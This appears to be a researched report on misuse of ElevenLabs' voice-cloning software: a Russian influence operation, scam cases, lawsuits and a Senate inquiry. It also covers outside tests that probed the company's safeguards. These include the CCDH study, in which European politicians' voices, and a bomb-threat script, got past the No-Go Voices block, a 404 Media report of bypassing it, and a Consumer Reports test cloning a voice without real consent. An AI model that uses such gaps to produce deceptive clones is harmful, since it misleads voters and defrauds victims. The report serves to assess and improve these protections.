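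The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts a case study by ElevenLabs (2026) about its use of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The case study isn't an independent audit, because NIST doesn't validate or endorse the organisations or their approaches, according to its *Use Cases*.

In February 2026, ElevenLabs also announced a three-year research partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The company is giving researchers access to its voice models to test whether people can tell that they are talking to an AI agent, and whether knowing this changes how they behave or what they share. The results could inform rules on disclosing the use of AI, but the research doesn't measure how often ElevenLabs catches people who break its policy.

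## What misuse has got past the policy, and what have outside tests found?

The Biden robocall of January 2024 is the best-documented serious misuse of ElevenLabs' software, because an outside company matched the recording to the software without relying on ElevenLabs' own tool. The evidence in other cases is weaker. Much of what outsiders know about the safeguards comes from researchers who tried to make recordings that the rules forbid.

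### A Russian influence operation

From at least December 2023, a network of more than 500 social media accounts posted videos and images meant to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Recorded Future concluded in *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) that the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, was almost certainly responsible. The US government accuses the company of running another influence operation, Doppelgänger.

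Many of the videos had AI-generated voiceovers in Russian, English, German, Polish, French or Turkish. In a sample of 400 accounts, the researchers found 1,190 videos but only 233 different scripts, an average of about five videos per script. Some videos accused Ukrainian officials of buying luxury villas with foreign aid and public money. Others suggested that US aid to Ukraine depended on the 2024 presidential election, or played down Kamala Harris's role in foreign policy.

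A minority of the videos had human narrators, who typically spoke English with a noticeable Russian accent. Synthetic narration avoids that giveaway and lets a small team publish in languages that none of its members speaks well.

Recorded Future rated it "very likely" in its key findings, but only "likely" in its more detailed discussion, that several commercial tools, including ElevenLabs, were used to produce the voices. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, which relayed TechCrunch's coverage, the researchers ran clips through ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier and got a match. This is weaker evidence than Pindrop's analysis of the Biden robocall.

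The operators may not have cloned anyone. A stock voice would have been enough for these videos, and neither the consent rules nor No-Go Voices would have blocked one. The more relevant rule is in the policy of 30 April 2024, excerpted in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). It banned content that promoted interference with democratic processes, "including disinformation campaigns". The videos about the US election seem to fit that description. A misleading video about Ukrainian tanks fits it less well, but ElevenLabs' terms also prohibited harming others by misleading them.

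Moderators would have struggled to recognise some of these scripts because the operators often used real quotations from Western news articles out of context, so a script could read like an ordinary news summary. The clearest signs of a campaign were outside ElevenLabs' platform, where many accounts posted identical material during Russian office hours and stopped on Russian holidays.

Synthetic voices made the videos easier to produce, but the videos attracted very little engagement, and Recorded Future judged that they very likely had minimal impact on public opinion. On the meme site 9gag, many users recognised the accounts as fake.

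Whether ElevenLabs closed the accounts behind the voiceovers is unconfirmed.

### Why fraud is harder to trace

Criminals were interested in ElevenLabs early on. Recorded Future chose the company as the case study for its 2023 research on voice cloning because ElevenLabs' software was among the most accessible and popular. It concluded that such tools made low-risk impersonation schemes easier for inexperienced English-speaking criminals, but this finding doesn't connect ElevenLabs to any particular theft.

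Linking a fake voice to the company whose software produced it usually requires a recording. Journalists could obtain the Biden message and test it, but someone who answers a call from a "grandson" in jail rarely records it. Even if the police catch the caller, they can prove fraud without identifying the software.

In a letter to ElevenLabs published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan described several scam cases from New Hampshire, the state she represents. In one, a New York man went to prison for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three families. Victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives. In another, police in Merrimack County investigated dozens of reports of scam calls, and one resident had paid $5,000. Hassan did not identify the software used in either case, so neither is evidence against ElevenLabs.

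The cases investigators trace may also overstate ElevenLabs' share of misuse, because the company's free public detector makes it easy to test for audio made with its software. If a competitor offers no detector, investigators are less likely to link a fake to it. Siwei Lyu, the media forensics specialist who examined the Biden robocall, said ElevenLabs' classifier was among the first tools he checked because the software was so widely used, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

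### Tests with politicians' voices

In March 2024, the technology site 404 Media reported that users could still get past the No-Go Voices block on Biden's voice.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, ran a broader test that May. It chose the six publicly available voice cloning tools with the most web traffic. With each tool, its researchers tried to generate audio of eight politicians making five false statements each, for 40 tests per tool and 240 in total. In one statement, the politician told people not to vote because of bomb threats at polling stations. In others, the politician admitted to misusing campaign funds or said election officials counted their votes twice.

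The researchers counted a test as a safety failure if the tool produced a convincing clip in a recognisable voice and at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people. Of the 240 tests, 193 (80%) failed.

| Tool | Convincing | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
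| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |

ElevenLabs had the best result of the six tools in the study. It produced convincing fakes in 35% of its tests, compared with about 90% for the other five combined, and was the only tool with any blocked recordings.

However, ElevenLabs' protection depended on the politician's country. It blocked all 25 attempts to clone the voices of American and British politicians (Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer). It blocked none of the 15 attempts to clone the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and two members of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. Fourteen of those 15 attempts produced convincing clips, weeks before the European Parliament elections of June 2024.

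This pattern matches ElevenLabs' February announcement that No-Go Voices would start with candidates in the US and the UK. The researchers used the same five statements for every politician, so they also submitted the bomb threat message in the three European voices, and ElevenLabs didn't block it. If its moderation system checked those scripts before generating the audio, it failed to stop an obvious attempt to keep people from voting.

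The rules already prohibited these clips. The April 2024 policy banned false claims that could discourage voting and the impersonation of candidates or elected officials "for non-satirical purposes". Breton held an appointed post, so the second ban may not have covered him, but the terms separately prohibited deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent. The April policy also allowed political advertising with prior written approval. ElevenLabs announced a complete ban on campaigning that autumn, which appears to have removed this option.

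Reporting 40 tests makes ElevenLabs' result look more precise than it is. No-Go Voices blocks voices rather than particular sentences, so the five results for each politician were not independent. In effect, the study checked whether eight people were on the list and found that five were. The researchers also judged whether the clips were convincing themselves, instead of playing them to ordinary listeners.

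The Center's own report concluded that none of the six tools had sufficient measures, which contradicts Global News' account that the researchers considered ElevenLabs' safeguards sufficient.

These results apply to the list as of May 2024, before ElevenLabs expanded it. It is unconfirmed whether the list now covers the three European politicians.

### A test with an ordinary person's voice

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of how well ElevenLabs, Descript, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify protect people who aren't famous. Its researchers used each company's product to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

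Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs only required the researchers to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, and the other three also relied on the user's word. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better but still unreliable protections.

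ElevenLabs was one of the few companies that charged for cloning, and Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* puts the fee at $5. The company responded to the findings by listing its safeguards. But No-Go Voices, which had given it the best result in the test with politicians, covers only well-known people, which explains how ElevenLabs could still be among the weakest companies in this test.

The Consumer Reports assessment covered only one person's voice and didn't measure how often customers clone people without permission. But one successful attempt is enough to show that a company doesn't always check consent. The investigative news outlet Proof also examined eight cloning platforms in June 2024 and, according to Hassan's letter, found that most companies made little or no attempt to confirm that the speaker had agreed.

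Consumer Reports wanted companies to adopt a technical check on consent and collect information about customers' identities. When it presented its findings to a US Senate subcommittee later in 2025, it suggested that companies could have speakers read a script agreeing to the cloning. By reading it, speakers would confirm that they are present and learn what they are agreeing to.

Since the Consumer Reports test, ElevenLabs seems to have tightened one safeguard and relaxed another. It now requires a live voice check for at least some Instant clones, which could have stopped the researchers, but free users can apparently clone a voice without a credit card again. Repeating the test with a free account would show whether an ordinary person's voice is safer than it was in 2025.

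### Lawsuits over ElevenLabs' own use of voices

In these tests, a user made the clone, but two professional audiobook narrators have accused ElevenLabs itself of cloning their voices. They sued in a federal court in Delaware on 29 August 2024. According to Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024), they said the company had not obtained their consent or paid them, and had let customers use the clones for free under the names "Bella" and "Adam".

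The Prohibited Use Policy could not resolve this dispute because it binds ElevenLabs' customers, not the company. A customer who chose Adam to narrate a cookery video would have broken no rule and had no reason to suspect a problem. Reporting that customer would not have helped the narrator, who objected to ElevenLabs offering the voice at all.

The narrators therefore relied on the law, accusing ElevenLabs of misappropriation and of violating their right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their identity without permission. They also sued under a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, accusing the company of bypassing the technical protection on copyrighted works and removing information that identifies a work or its owner.

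The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025. *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted this as the first settlement among 48 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. The case closed that November, according to the same blog's *Vacker v. Eleven Labs is officially settled and closed* (2025). The blog gave no terms. Because the case settled, the court did not decide whether Bella and Adam came from the narrators' recordings.

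A broader lawsuit followed on 11 May 2026, when the law firm Loevy & Loevy (2026) filed a complaint for seven people, including journalists and audiobook narrators, who want to represent others in the same position. They allege that ElevenLabs used recordings of professional speakers to train its cloning products. The firm describes it as a complaint under Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which generally requires a company to get written consent before it collects a person's voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify someone by their voice.

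These allegations are unproven. They also describe a different kind of harm from the Delaware case, where the narrators could point to two specific voices. If a company trains a model on thousands of speakers, the voices it offers may not sound like any one of them. A radio reporter whose work went into the training data might then have no clone to report to ElevenLabs for removal.

### Questions from the US Senate

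Hassan, the ranking member (senior minority-party member) of the Joint Economic Committee, sent her letter to ElevenLabs on 16 April 2026, along with similar ones to Lovo, Speechify and Veed. In the committee's press release, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), her office cited an FBI figure of more than $893 million in reported losses to AI-related scams in 2025. That total covers scams involving any kind of AI, so it doesn't measure losses from voice cloning alone or from any one company's software.

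Many of Hassan's questions were about how well ElevenLabs enforced its rules. She asked how many users it had banned for scams and how it kept them from returning. She also asked how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had caught only after the clone was made. For No-Go Voices, she asked how often the system stopped a user in real time and how often it failed. Outside testers can't measure these figures, because only ElevenLabs can see what its customers attempt.

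Her letter also raised a risk that checks on cloning don't address. ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", including one called "the sophisticated charmer". Hassan mentioned them in connection with romance scams. A scammer who pretends to love a victim to get money doesn't need to sound like any particular person, so a stock voice is enough. ElevenLabs would have to recognise the fraud from the script or the user's behaviour, or learn of it from a report.

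According to the letter, ElevenLabs prohibits cloning a minor's voice, but its library included a "school boy" voice and its design tool could produce adolescent ones. Hassan asked how the company prevented users from exploiting these voices.

The letter requested information and set no deadline. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) noted that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing. An ElevenLabs spokesperson told Axios that the company had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including a block on cloning celebrities and public figures and automated and human reviews. These are the same kinds of protection that ElevenLabs lists publicly. The company does not appear to have published answers to Hassan's questions about how often these protections work.
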